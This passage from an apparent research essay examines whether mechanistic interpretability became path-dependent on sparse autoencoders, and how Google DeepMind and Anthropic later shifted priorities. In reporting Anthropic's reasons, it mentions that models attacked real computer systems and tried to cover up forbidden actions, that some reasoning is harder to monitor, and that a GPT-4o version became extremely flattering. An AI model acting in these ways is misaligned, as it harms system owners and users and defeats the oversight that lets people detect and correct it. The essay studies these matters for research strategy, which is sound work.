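Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether researchers should expect to settle on one unit. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only correct one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. If they are right, using several units is not itself a problem. Path dependence would still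 do harm if it led researchers to use a familiar unit for a purpose that another served better, as when they trained SAEs to detect concepts they could already name.

### Reversals

Google DeepMind's record is strong evidence that past investment in SAEs did not keep the team committed to them. If path dependence were strong, the teams that had invested most should have been the slowest to abandon SAEs. Google DeepMind had built one of the largest public collections, yet it published its own negative results about 18 months after the founding papers. By December 2025, it had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in general.

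The timing is still consistent with some social influence. Two months before Google DeepMind published its results, *AxBench* had found that SAEs were worse than simple methods at steering, but Sharkey dates the crisis to the DeepMind results. Researchers may have given more weight to criticism from a team that had championed SAEs. Sharkey's own explanation is that problems had been accumulating and the DeepMind results finally triggered the crisis.

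Anthropic, which did more than any other company to popularise SAEs, has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction.

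Lindsey gives several reasons. First, monitoring a model through its written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, models have misbehaved in practice, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why, and interpretability is a natural way to study what a model was "thinking" at the time.

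These reasons concern what Anthropic needs now, and they do not imply that decomposition failed or that another unit is better. The statement is therefore good evidence that a large research programme can change direction despite its past investment, but weaker evidence that it did so because of comparisons between units.

Researchers connected with Anthropic also continue to work with different units. In the company's fellowship programme, a project by Der, Kamath and Thompson produced a new kind of SAE in June 2026, and one by Shone and Dunlap returned to neurons in November. Overall, path dependence seems to have delayed some comparisons by a year or more without preventing them.

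### Whether cheap methods could become entrenched

In the example with ten teams, path dependence came from the 0.5 that each project added for the next. This benefit should be smaller with probes and steering vectors, because a new team can make its own quickly. A team that has done almost no work on a probe also has little reason to defend it.

The work around a probe can be much harder to replace than the probe itself. Alfano and colleagues' cyber misuse probe, for example, needed over a million labelled passages. Once a company has built such a dataset and connected the probe to its service, its next monitor will probably be another probe that scores slightly better on the same labels. That score could become an internal measure, like reconstruction error, because it doesn't measure how well the probe detects kinds of misuse that nobody thought to label.

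The J-lens already has some of the features that helped SAEs spread. Within months of its publication, researchers had produced two modified versions, the R-lens and the J++ lens, and the team behind the original helped with the second. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the J++ lens as a drop-in replacement for the original, and they have released code, fitted lenses and an interactive demonstration. These make it easy for newcomers to use lenses, and easy to keep improving single-word readouts even for questions that single words cannot answer. But critics have tested the J-lens against simpler methods much sooner than they tested SAEs, and have published a failed replication.

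The demand for quick results could also narrow the field. Potts (2025) says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no circuit or activation helped to explain or fix the problem. Potts wants more methods that lead directly from analysis to better models, but acknowledges that this preference favours some approaches and could narrow the field's mission. He also recommends deeper theoretical work and more applications outside AI safety, and recalls that people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end.

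Methods that take little compute could also make it harder to return to other units. If companies hire mainly people who build monitors, fewer researchers will know how to trace a circuit or test an algorithm. Outsiders could not fully make up for this, because they cannot study the companies' internal models. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's results on neurons apply to models with unpublished architectures, although some of the results probably do.
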